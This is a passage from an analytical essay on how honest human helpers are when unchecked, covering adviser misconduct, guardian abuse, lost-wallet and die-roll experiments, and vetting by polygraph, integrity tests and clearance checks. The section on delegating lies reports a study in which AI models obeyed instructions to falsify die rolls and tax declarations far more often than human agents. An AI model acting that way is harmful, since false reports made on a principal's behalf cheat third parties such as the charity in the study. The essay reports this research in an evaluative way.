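Bad luck can't explain most of the recorded misconduct. Among registered advisers with a record, 27 per cent had two or more cases. The economists could observe advisers for an average of 3.6 years after their first case, so if misconduct struck at random, the share with a second would be:

1 − 0.994^3.6 = 2.1%

Of advisers who had a case, 11 per cent had another within a year, and nine years later the yearly rate was still 1.5 per cent. The yearly rate of medical malpractice is roughly 1 per cent, but more than half of American doctors have been affected at some point, so malpractice looks much more like chance. The advisers' repeat cases don't prove dishonesty, since incompetent advisers would also have repeat cases.

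Many firms get rid of offenders. In the year after misconduct, 48 per cent of offenders left their firm, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who left found work at another advisory firm within a year, so only 27 per cent of all offenders left the industry. The new firms paid about $15,000 a year less and employed more advisers with misconduct records.

An employer may have little financial reason to be stricter. Egan and colleagues estimate that dismissing an offender saves a firm about $55,000 in expected settlements over the next year. Offenders who kept their jobs brought in about $52,000 a year more than those who lost them. These are rough averages, but they suggest why a firm might forgive an adviser who sells a lot.

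The share of advisers with a record of misconduct varies widely between firms. In 2015 it was almost one in five at Oppenheimer, compared with 1 in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. The share across the industry has hardly changed since. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) puts it at about 1 in 15. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports the three researchers' figures from early 2024 for the roughly 450 firms with at least 100 advisers. At a quarter of these firms, fewer than 2 per cent of advisers had a record, while at the worst 1 per cent of firms the share was 36 per cent. Oppenheimer's share had fallen to 17 per cent.

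Publicity may have helped a little. The 2016 study named the 20 large firms with the highest shares of advisers with misconduct records, and newspapers repeated the list. Over the next few years the average share at those firms fell from 12.3 to 11 per cent, while it stayed the same at the next 20 firms. But a firm can lower its share by dismissing advisers with records, and Egan says one of the worst firms was doing so. Some of those advisers presumably found new clients elsewhere, so the fall doesn't show that fewer people lost money.

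### Guardians whose clients can't complain

An American court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can no longer make decisions. Some states call a person who manages only the money a conservator. The equivalent in England and Wales is a deputy. Many people avoid the need for a court by signing a power of attorney while they are well, which names someone they trust to act for them later. That person is called an attorney but is often not a lawyer.

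Nobody knows how many American guardians steal. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) found little data on how many guardians served older people, how many older people had guardians or how many cases of abuse there were. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, a review for the Justice Department, gave 1.3 million as the best estimate of the number of adult guardianships. None of the experts they interviewed and surveyed in state court offices could supply the number of confirmed cases of abuse.

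Courts depend heavily on guardians themselves for information. Guardians are supposed to file regular reports and accounts, but some never do, and courts don't always read the ones they get. Most states have no formal process for complaints and no programme of visits to check on people with guardians.

The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) has better figures for England and Wales. The office registers powers of attorney, supervises deputies and investigates suspected abuse by attorneys or deputies.

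| April 2025 to March 2026 | Number | Share of registered arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Registered powers of attorney and deputyships | 10,684,701 | – |
| Concerns raised | 13,183 | 1 in 810 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,645 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Investigations leading to court action | About 390 | 1 in 27,000 |

The rate of 1 in 27,000 is based on all registered powers of attorney, so it is too low for attorneys who are actually managing someone's affairs. Many people who have signed a power of attorney still manage their own affairs, and some have signed two, one for money and one for health. If a tenth of the registered powers were in use, which is a guess, the rate would be about 1 in 2,700.

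Not every case is theft. In one that went to court, a local authority reported attorneys who were giving away a person's money and neglecting that person's care. The attorneys refused to produce accounts, so the office obtained bank records, which showed that the person was in debt. The neglect had led to serious injuries, and the court revoked the attorneys' powers. In another case, a care home threatened to evict a resident over unpaid fees. The attorneys turned out to be honest but overwhelmed, because they couldn't decide whether to sell the resident's house. Of the investigations that closed that year, 82 per cent needed no further action because the office had resolved the problem or found no evidence of one.

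### What reviews and audits of accounts found

*Protecting the Assets of Our Most Vulnerable in Minnesota* (Hubert, 2012) describes a 2005 Los Angeles Times review of more than 2,400 California conservatorship cases, which found theft, neglect and incompetence that the courts had overlooked. A judge had ruled in 1995 that one professional conservator took $48,885 from an account to finance a loan to a business partner. The conservator was supposed to give up all his cases, but he kept working and later went to prison for stealing from four other clients. Since 1999, state law had required courts to report such removals, but only 2 of California's 58 counties had done so.

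In 2006, Ramsey County, Minnesota, sought to remove a conservator from its cases after auditors found discrepancies in her accounts. She was still working as a conservator in Rice County in 2010, and prosecutors later accused her of taking nearly $69,000 from ten people. She could move to clients who didn't know her history, as a financial adviser can by changing firms, but she didn't have the public record that follows an adviser.

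Minnesota has since tightened its checks. The Minnesota Judicial Branch audits every conservator's first annual account and checks later accounts above $10,000 at regular intervals. The Star Tribune reported one case in which spending from a brain-injured man's account had risen by 58 per cent in a year, and auditors noticed charges at a beachwear shop. The court replaced his daughter as conservator and ordered her to repay $24,746. Some other conservators, who had presumably expected nobody to look, have returned money soon after learning that an audit was coming.

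Victims of financial exploitation rarely report it themselves. A Utah study that Hubert cites examined 57 confirmed cases of financial exploitation of older people by anyone, not just guardians. Victims made only 2 per cent of the reports, while relatives made 33 per cent and bank employees 21 per cent. The average loss was about $90,000, and only one case led to an arrest.

In Utah, 72 per cent of the offenders were family members. But InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Study Confirms Advisor Concern for Client Elder Abuse* reports that six of the eight cases GAO described in 2016 involved professional guardians or their assistants. A family can't use either figure to decide whom to choose without knowing how many relatives and professionals were honest.

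### Does defection rise as the ability to check falls?

Egan and colleagues found very different rates of misconduct at two American arms of the Swiss bank UBS. About 1 in 7 advisers at UBS Financial Services, which serves private customers, had a misconduct record, compared with 1 in 70 at UBS Securities, whose staff probably deal with professional investors. But the two groups do different jobs, and traders who never meet private customers have little chance to cheat them.

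Broader comparisons show the same pattern, though the differences are smaller. Among investment advisory firms, those that served ordinary savers had 0.2 percentage points more new misconduct a year, a third of the average rate. Across counties, an extra ten percentage points of residents over 65 went with 0.34 points more misconduct a year, and an extra ten points of graduates went with 0.19 points less. Richer counties also had more misconduct. Their residents have more money to take, but they aren't obviously worse at checking an adviser's work.

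Egan and colleagues separated cases started by customers from those started by firms or regulators, to check whether ordinary savers and older people simply complain more. Both kinds of case were more common at firms serving ordinary savers, and in older and less educated counties. This is fairly good evidence that the difference is real, although regulators may watch such firms more closely. People who don't understand their investments probably miss more misconduct than experts do, which would make the true difference larger than the recorded one.

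The known rate of court action against guardians and attorneys, even at 1 in 2,700, is far below the 1 in 167 for advisers, although their clients are the least able to check them. This seems to contradict the pattern, but a client who can't detect theft also can't report it. Suppose that 3 per cent of advisers cheat each year and a fifth of those are caught, while 5 per cent of attorneys cheat and only one in a hundred of those is caught. The known rates would be 0.6 per cent for advisers and 0.05 per cent for attorneys, so advisers would appear to cheat twelve times as often even though attorneys actually cheated more. The official figures can't show whether this is happening or attorneys really are more honest, which they may be, since people usually choose an attorney they know well.

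### Do dishonest helpers look for vulnerable clients?

Weak checking could lead to more defection in two ways. Ordinary people may give in to temptation when nobody can catch them, or people who are already dishonest may choose jobs where clients are easy to cheat. Better hiring would help much more with the second problem than with the first.

The adviser data allow a rough estimate of how much sorting matters. At firms that serve ordinary savers, the share of advisers with a record was 3.4 percentage points higher than at other firms. Within the same firm, county and year, advisers with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to have new misconduct. The extra offenders would therefore add:

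0.034 × 2.4 = 0.08 percentage points

That is about 40 per cent of the 0.2-point difference in new misconduct between the two kinds of firm. The estimate could be too low, because it counts dishonest advisers as honest if they have never been caught. It could also be too high, because some of the offenders may have been honest until they joined a firm with trusting clients.

Dishonest advisers seem to gather at certain firms. When the share of a firm's advisers with new misconduct was one percentage point higher, the share of recent offenders among its recruits the next year was 0.72 percentage points higher. Such firms were also less likely to part with an adviser after misconduct. The Minnesota conservator may be another example of this sorting, because she had been suspended from practising law since 1995 and had moved to work with weaker supervision.

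Sorting is a less convincing explanation for theft within families. A son is already related to his mother before she develops dementia, although a greedy son may be the first to volunteer to manage her money. If relatives commit most of the financial exploitation of older people, as they did in the Utah cases, many of them probably didn't plan to steal until they controlled the account.

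## Experiments on honesty when nobody is watching

A son who empties his mother's account may have been dishonest all along or may have given in because nobody could catch him. Records of real thefts rarely let researchers separate these explanations, because people choose their jobs and principals watch some helpers more closely than others. In an experiment, researchers decide who faces a temptation, how large it is and whether anyone could find out.

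### 17,303 lost wallets

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, an assistant went into a bank, museum, post office, hotel or police station and told an employee at the counter that the wallet had been lying in the street. The assistant claimed to be in a hurry and left without giving contact details or asking for a receipt.

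Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45 in local money. The researchers added a third version with $94.15 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. They counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results.

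| Money in wallet | Reported, 40 countries | Reported, US, UK and Poland | Public's forecast for US | Economists' forecast for US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 51% | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | – | 72% | 55% | 66% |

In 38 of the 40 countries, people reported wallets with money more often than wallets without it. Only 29 per cent of the economists and 18 per cent of the public surveyed had predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money.

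Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the increase, which was about the same whether or not the building had security cameras or other people were present, and didn't depend on American states' laws on lost property. More than 98 per cent of the money came back in the wallets the researchers collected, so employees weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest. In surveys, people didn't expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

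Cohn and colleagues think employees had two motives for reporting wallets. Wallets with a key, which is useful only to the owner, were 9.2 percentage points more likely to be reported than wallets without one, so some employees cared about the owner. They think the other motive was not wanting to feel like a thief, because people said in surveys that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. An employee can tell himself he was too busy to report a wallet with no money, but that excuse is harder to believe if he keeps $94.

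The reporting rates are less informative about theft. Most people who didn't report an empty wallet probably just didn't bother, which is neglect rather than defection. Some of the 28 per cent who didn't report a wallet containing $94 surely kept the money, but the number of emails doesn't show how many did.

### What the emails missed

Reporting rates varied widely between countries, and China's was the lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that an email is a poor test of honesty there, because someone may keep a wallet safe and wait for the owner to come back. They repeated the experiment at about 500 places in ten Chinese cities, then went back for the wallets. Only 27.4 per cent of the owners had received an email, according to 网易's press report *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets. So at least half of the employees gave the wallet back without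 having emailed the owner.

Three of the original researchers responded in a letter, *A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures*, that emails are still the better sign of honesty. *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”* gives their figures. Among the recovered wallets that had contained money, 13 per cent were missing some of it when the employee hadn't emailed, compared with 5 per cent when the employee had. The difference is suggestive, but it could easily be due to chance.

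Their criticism of a second claim was stronger. Yang and colleagues had reported that employees kept more wallets safe in parts of China with a more collectivist culture, which they measured by the share of farmland used for rice. But the study's statistical model also included a separate term for each city, which already contained all the information in the rice figures. Changing which city served as the baseline, which should make no difference, turned the effect of collectivism from positive to negative. In *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that this was an error, though he took no position on what the wallets show about honesty.

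Email was a bad choice for China. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China…*, let finders contact the owner through WeChat, the country's main messaging app. Finders in Shanghai and Beijing reported 59.3 per cent of the wallets, none of which contained money, compared with 7 per cent of Cohn's empty wallets in China. The team warns against comparing the two figures directly because the designs differed in other ways. For example, some of the team's wallets carried messages encouraging people to report them.

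Going back to ask for the wallet is itself a kind of check, so it doesn't show what the employee would have done if nobody had ever come. It does help to estimate theft, though. In the Chinese replication, 22 per cent of wallets were never recovered, and cash was missing from about 10 per cent of the recovered wallets that had contained any. If wallets with money disappeared as often as empty ones, between 8 and 30 per cent of the employees who received cash may have taken some. The lower figure assumes that all the missing wallets were mislaid, and the higher that all were stolen.

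### What 600 die rolls can show

In the wallet study, an employee had at least met the person who handed over the wallet. The economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi devised a test in which researchers can't detect individual lies. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. A fair die produces each number about equally often, so lying still shows up in the group's results.

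Suppose 600 people each roll once and receive $1 for every point they report:

| Number | Expected rolls | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 135 |
| 6 | 100 | 180 |

If everyone were honest, they would receive about $2,100 in total. If everyone reported a six, they would receive $3,600. These reports are worth $2,550, so:

share of possible gain taken = (2,550 − 2,100) ÷ (3,600 − 2,100) = 30%

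The table also gives a rough idea of how many people lied. Nobody has a reason to report a one falsely, so about 50 of the 100 people who rolled a one told the truth and the other 50 lied. The 80 sixes beyond the expected number must have come from the 500 people who rolled something lower, so about 16 per cent of those people falsely reported a six. If half of all participants were willing to lie, the remaining 34 per cent lied but claimed less than a six, for example by reporting a two as a four.

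The estimate that half were liars is probably too high, because people who rolled a one had the most to gain. Chance isn't a serious problem in a group this size, since 600 honest reports would nearly always include between about 82 and 118 ones.

### How much people lie

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that paid people according to the die rolls, coin flips or similar draws they reported. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries, including students, bankers, children and nuns. On average, participants took only 23 per cent of what they could have gained by lying. If the best report paid $1 and the worst paid nothing, the average participant would earn 62 cents, compared with 50 cents for honest reports.

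*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed more than 550 experiments with 44,050 observations. Many of its die and coin experiments are also in the other review, so the two reviews aren't independent, but it adds two tasks. In one, a participant can send another player a false message that costs the other player money. In the other, participants solve number puzzles and report their own scores.

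| Task | Share who lied | Share of possible gain taken |
|---|---|---|
| False message to another player | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 30% | 31% |
| Die roll | At most 52% | 30% |
| Number puzzles | 48% | 17% |

A coin flip allows only a complete lie, but die rolls and puzzles allow small ones. In the die experiments, at least 48 per cent of participants were honest, so at most 52 per cent lied. Participants took 30 per cent of the possible gain, so at most about 30 per cent can have lied fully by falsely claiming the highest number. If 52 per cent did lie, at least 22 per cent of participants lied only partially, but if fewer lied, there may have been fewer partial liars or none. In the puzzles, nearly half of the participants claimed too much, but usually not by much, and some may have miscounted.

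These averages call for some caution. Students took part in about three quarters of Gerlach's experiments, and most earlier comparisons had found them less honest than other people. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs that researchers had selectively published striking results, and correcting for this lowers the estimate for die rolls. But some apparently honest participants may never have realised they could lie.

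Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why most refrain from lying. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they got the high-paying or the low-paying outcome. When the chance of a high-paying draw rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie earned the same amount in both cases, but claiming a high-paying draw looks less suspicious when most draws are high-paying. People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could see the true result, even though the procedure hid participants' identities.

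The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. This suggests both speakers in Byrnes's dialogue are partly right. The pessimist is right that an imagined audience matters, because people lie more when a lie is harder to notice. But concern for reputation can't be the whole explanation, because Abeler and colleagues tested a model in which people care only about looking honest, and it didn't match the pattern of reports.

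### Delegating the lie

People who don't want to think of themselves as liars may find it easier to let someone else do the lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked Americans to report ten die rolls, worth 1 to 6 cents each. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave the job to a simple computer program. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they instructed it:

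| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Participants who reported for themselves were far more honest than those in most die experiments. The rolls appeared on a screen, so participants may have suspected that the researchers could see them, and the most anyone could earn was 60 cents.

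The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect, because choosing any of the six settings below the accuracy end counted as a request to cheat. Someone who chose a setting near the middle may have considered it a reasonable compromise. Still, the results were similar with different labels on the dial, and the drop to 50 per cent with example data is hard to explain this way. People seem more willing to cheat when they can avoid spelling out the lie.

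In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI model to report the rolls. Roughly a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with little difference between those for humans and those for AI models. When asked to cheat fully, the AI models obeyed about 95 per cent of the time and the humans about 40 per cent, even though the humans earned more by obeying. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which are now old. Ending the instructions with a sentence that explicitly forbade false reports made the models much more honest, but a general reminder about fairness had little effect on the three newer ones.

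The gap was smaller in a task about tax, where a share of any declared income went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, AI agents obeyed 61 per cent of the time and human agents 26 per cent. But the two groups were equally likely to be fully honest, with 35 per cent of each declaring all the income. Most of the remaining humans declared some of it.

These results complicate the goal of making an AI as faithful as a good human helper, because the human agents who refused to cheat disobeyed their principal's instructions and so, strictly speaking, defected. The AI models that cheated were faithful to their principals but dishonest towards everyone else. The Red Cross would prefer to deal with the human agents, but a principal who wants a helper that always obeys would prefer the models.

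### From pocket money to a career of temptation

The experiments support the first premise of the argument from human helpers better than any employment record does. Roughly half of the participants in die-rolling experiments told the truth when they could have earned more money by lying and nobody could have proved that they lied. So their honesty can't have depended entirely on the risk of punishment.

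It is much harder to say what these people would do for a large sum. The most that anyone could gain by lying in Abeler's studies was about $50, while the median fraud in ACFE's cases cost the employer $104,000, roughly 2,000 times as much. Within the experiments, larger stakes made almost no difference. In one comparison of the studies, the share of the possible gain that people took rose by 0.3 percentage points with each extra dollar at stake, and in another it fell by 0.5. If the first trend continued, everyone would lie fully at around $250, and if the second did, nobody would lie at around $50. Neither is believable, so we can't use the trends to predict what people would do for $100,000. The wallet study has the same limit, since $94 is rarely enough to solve anyone's financial problems.

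A helper also faces temptation again and again. Suppose a bookkeeper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in on any working day. Over 30 years of 250 days each, the chance that she gives in at least once is:

1 − 0.9999^7,500 = 53%

This would be far too pessimistic if honesty is mostly a settled habit, because someone who resists temptation one day will then probably resist it the next. The experiments offer some support for this, since participants who reported up to 50 times in a row took less, on average, than those who reported once. But an hour-long experiment can't test whether people stay honest through a divorce, a gambling debt or the kind of inflation that preceded Smirnov's thefts of uranium.

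Participants were dealing with strangers, which could bias the results in either direction. A participant owes the researchers nothing, whereas a nurse may love the patient she has cared for, or have come to resent him. People lied to about the same extent in the few die experiments where the money came from another participant instead of the researchers, but that participant was still a stranger.

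People who lie about die rolls do seem to behave worse elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite studies that link the die task to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. These are all fairly minor, like most of the thefts that employees admit in anonymous surveys. Lying about a die roll for a dollar is probably a poor predictor of selling secrets, since about half of participants may lie in the task and hardly any clearance holders are known to have sold secrets.

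Experiments of this size also could not measure very rare betrayals, even with realistic stakes. If all 44,390 people in Abeler's review had been honest, the true share of liars could still have been as high as 1 in 15,000, far above the known rate of espionage among clearance holders.

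## What vetting can and cannot find out

Employers vet people before or during their service to predict who will stay honest when nobody is watching. An employer who could predict this reliably would have much less need of locks and audits. If vetting works very well, the low rate of spying among clearance holders may reflect careful selection more than how faithful people ordinarily are. Anyone hoping to match that rate with AI would then need an equally good way of choosing between models.

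### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Several American agencies screen their staff with the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as breathing rate while an examiner asks questions. The Energy Department was worried about security at its laboratories and asked for a scientific review of the practice. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's resulting report, includes an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

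Everyone in the example takes the test, and the agency decides how strong a reaction counts as failing. The test's sensitivity is the share of spies who fail it, and a false positive is an innocent person who fails. The example assumes an accuracy of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy has a 90 per cent chance of reacting more strongly than a randomly chosen innocent employee. On this scale, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

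| | Threshold that catches most spies | Middle threshold | Threshold that accuses few innocents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail (sensitivity) | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 340 | 39 |
| Share of innocent people who fail | 16% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 21 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,200 |

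The chance that someone who fails is a spy is the number of spies who fail divided by everyone who fails. For the strictest and the most lenient thresholds:

8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = 0.5%

2 ÷ (2 + 39) = 4.9%

With the strict threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and the test doesn't help it distinguish the spies from the others. With the lenient threshold, it has to investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies pass the test and go back to work.

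These figures are too optimistic, because the National Research Council thought polygraph screening was highly unlikely to reach an accuracy of 0.90. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, covers weaker tests. A test that still catches eight spies in ten would wrongly flag about 450 innocent people for each spy caught at an accuracy of 0.80, and about 630 at 0.70.

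In practice, agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph tests, of which 290 (3 per cent) produced a significant reaction or useful information. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1 per cent had results it could not resolve. The National Research Council concluded that if Hanssen had taken three such tests during 15 years of spying, he would probably have passed them all. It also found that security officials widely believed that passing clears a person of suspicion. In the example, passing the lenient test lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200.

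A strict threshold also harms some of the people being vetted. At one time, several hundred CIA officers had unresolved polygraph results, and their careers stalled, sometimes for years.

### Why a rare trait defeats an imperfect test

The difficulty comes from how rare spies are, and it affects every imperfect test. Odds make this easier to see. If there is one spy for every 999 innocent people, the odds that a given person is a spy are 1 to 999. Failing a test changes the odds like this:

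odds after failing = odds before × (share of guilty who fail ÷ share of innocent who fail)

For the strict threshold, the multiplier is 0.80 ÷ 0.16, or 5, so failing the test raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:200. If detectives give the same test to suspects of whom half are guilty, failing raises the odds from 1:1 to 5:1, so 83 per cent of those who fail are guilty. A test can thus be quite useful in a criminal investigation and nearly useless for screening a whole workforce.

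By the same formula, someone who fails a screening test is more likely guilty than innocent only if the multiplier is larger than the number of innocent people per guilty one. If 1 person in 1,000 is a spy and the test catches 80 per cent of spies, it can fail no more than about 1 innocent person in 1,250. The polygraph in the example fails one innocent person in six. Real spies are also rarer than 1 in 1,000. Even if the authorities learn of only a tenth of all cases, about 1 clearance holder in 10,000 starts spying during a thirty-year career. If that were the share of spies among the people tested, the strict polygraph test would fail 2,000 innocent people for each spy it caught.

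Repeating the test would help if each result were independent. Four failures in a row would multiply the odds that someone was a spy by 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), raising the probability to 38 per cent, and about 41 per cent of spies would fail all four. But an innocent employee who panics when asked about treason is likely to panic every time, and a spy who has learned to control her reactions can do so repeatedly. Ana Montes, for example, practised for polygraph tests in Cuba. Combining different kinds of evidence, as doctors combine medical tests, might work better, but the National Research Council found no serious research on doing so to detect spies.

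The polygraph may still be useful as a threat. Some people confess when they think a machine will expose them, and others may decide not to spy. Neither benefit requires the machine to detect lies. The review found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a dummy they believe is real. It described some deterrence as likely, but found little research on how much.

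### Integrity tests

Ordinary theft is much more common than espionage, so it is easier to test for. Many employers give applicants a questionnaire called an integrity test. In overt tests, applicants answer questions about their views on stealing and sometimes about whether they have stolen. Personality-based tests use less obvious questions to measure traits such as dependability.

Researchers usually judge these tests by the correlation between people's scores and their behaviour at work, where 0 means the scores don't help predict behaviour and 1 means they predict it perfectly. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993), an influential study that combined the results of many others, put the correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.41. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and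 colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies that met stricter standards and put the correlation with job performance at only 0.15.

Job performance and honesty are different things, though. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) is an earlier report for the Defense Department centre that keeps the database of spies. It gives separate figures for misconduct, which includes theft, absenteeism and drug use.

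| Outcome | Ones and colleagues (1992) | Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other evidence | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records), 0.11 (other people's reports) |
| Detected theft only, among applicants | 0.13 | – |

Both teams found much higher correlations when employees reported their own misconduct, partly because the test and the outcome are then so alike. Someone who admits theft on one questionnaire will probably admit it on the next, while a careful thief denies it on both. Records, by contrast, include only misconduct that somebody noticed, so even a test that identified every thief would correlate poorly with them. The true correlation probably lies between the two.

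The most relevant figure for a principal is the 0.13 for overt tests given to job applicants, whose employers then watched for theft after hiring them. Ones and colleagues thought the true figure might be somewhat higher, but was unlikely to exceed 0.20 even if theft records were very unreliable. To see what 0.13 means, suppose that test scores and people's tendency to steal both follow a bell curve, and an employer rejects the fifth of applicants with the worst scores. The test would remove about 31 per cent of the most theft-prone 1 in 100 and leave the rest eligible for hire, whereas rejecting a fifth of applicants at random would remove 20 per cent of them.

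Financial interests may also affect the results. Companies that sell integrity tests carried out many of the studies, and they have an obvious reason to withhold disappointing results. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation between test scores and job performance of 0.27 in these companies' studies and 0.12 in everyone else's.

Defenders of the tests objected strongly. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included questionnaires that weren't integrity tests. They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and others' need not mean bias, since publishers might, for example, have access to employers who keep better records. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), replying for the companies in *Test Publishers' Perspective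 on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, complained that the analysis left out studies of whole workplaces over time and pointed out that employers normally use integrity tests along with other information.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, answered that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the others had checked the questionnaires against polygraphs and reported correlations as high as 0.80, but this is weak evidence for the questionnaires because polygraphs are themselves so unreliable. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to work out why the two meta-analyses disagreed. They ruled out the most likely explanations, including the choice of studies, and found that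 neither team had documented its data well enough to identify the cause.

The dispute matters less for theft than for general misconduct. The defenders' figure for detected theft, 0.13, is close to the critics' 0.15 for misconduct in employee records. Vetting this accurate can save a large shop some money, because even a small improvement in hiring reduces losses when many employees steal, but it isn't accurate enough to justify trusting a particular applicant with the safe.

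### What background investigations find

Investigators who check applicants for security clearances look at past conduct, including debts, arrests and foreign contacts. Figures on how many applicants they turn away are hard to find. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones's review of official figures for a recruitment website, reports that in 2015 the CIA denied 8.5 per cent and the NSA 6.1 per cent, while the FBI and the State Department each denied 0.1 per cent. These last two agencies may drop unsuitable applicants earlier and not count them as denials. Aftergood reports that the NSA's rate was 9.2 per cent a year earlier.

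The Defense Department, which handles most clearances, denied or revoked 1,810 in the 2021 fiscal year out of 836,461 cases, or about 1 in 460. But those cases include other kinds of personnel decisions. ClearanceJobs (2021) reports a much higher average of about 5,657 denials and revocations a year between 2016 and 2019. Poor record-keeping makes all such figures doubtful. One intelligence agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors in a quarter, but GAO found only 142 when it checked the files.

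Investigators mostly find financial trouble. Of 486 contractors whom the Defense Department turned down in 2017, 378 had money problems. Personal conduct, which includes lying on the application form, was a reason in 102 cases, drug use in 66 and foreign influence in 33. The investigations do find things that applicants hide. The department had given 165 of these contractors temporary clearances, and 151 of those had problems that came to light only when the full investigation finished.

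Checking applicants for debt is reasonable because money has motivated many spies, though huge numbers of people with debts would never sell a secret. An applicant denied clearance over debt was a worse risk on paper, but nobody will find out whether he would have betrayed anyone, because he never got access.

Even so, simple arithmetic limits how much these checks can explain. Suppose an agency turns away 5 per cent of applicants, who would have been 10 times as likely to defect as those it accepts. Relative to the rate among accepted staff, the rate without vetting would be:

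0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

Vetting would then have cut the defection rate by 31 per cent. For vetting to cut the rate to a tenth, rejected applicants would have to be 181 times as likely to defect as accepted ones. That is possible if the rejected applicants include most of the people sent by foreign services, but it seems unlikely when most were rejected over debt. The calculation leaves out people who never apply because they expect to fail, so vetting may reduce defection by more than an estimate based on denial rates.

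No published study seems to have compared vetted and unvetted people in similar jobs. A fair test would require an agency to clear some of the applicants it wanted to reject, which no agency is likely to try with real secrets. The nearest comparisons, between Top Secret and Secret holders and between companies that do and don't check job histories, are weak because the groups differ in other ways. Vetting most plausibly removes some untrustworthy people from a group that was already mostly trustworthy, at least with secrets.

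### People who change after they are hired

A check at entry can find only what is already there. Of the more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage and related crimes since the Second World War, almost all seem to have entered government service with no plan to spy. Montes is the best-known exception. Victor Manuel Rocha and Peter Debbins, who apparently also dealt with foreign intelligence before they joined, are probably others. A perfect lie-detector test for plans to spy, given to every recruit on the first day, would have caught these three and missed nearly all the other spies.

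The same is true of many other insiders, such as the uranium thief Leonid Smirnov and Indira Gandhi's guard Beant Singh, who served for years before they turned. In ACFE's study, 88 per cent of the background checks on fraudsters had turned up no red flags. Some of these people may have had a weakness from the start that a better test could have detected. But a test would have to predict how someone will respond to a divorce or a war that hasn't happened yet.

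The National Research Council made a similar criticism of polygraph tests for job applicants. Examiners ask about past acts, such as taking drugs, and use the answers to judge whether the applicant will leak secrets. The Council found no plausible theory connecting such acts to future leaks, and no evidence for one.

Governments also check people again after they start work. For decades, the US government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and relied mostly on their own reports in between. Some convicted spies said they saw this as a five-year opportunity and planned to leave before the next investigation. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search arrest, financial and other records, and an alert can start a review at any time. The nuclear forces' Personnel Reliability Program similarly relies on commanders to check personnel repeatedly.

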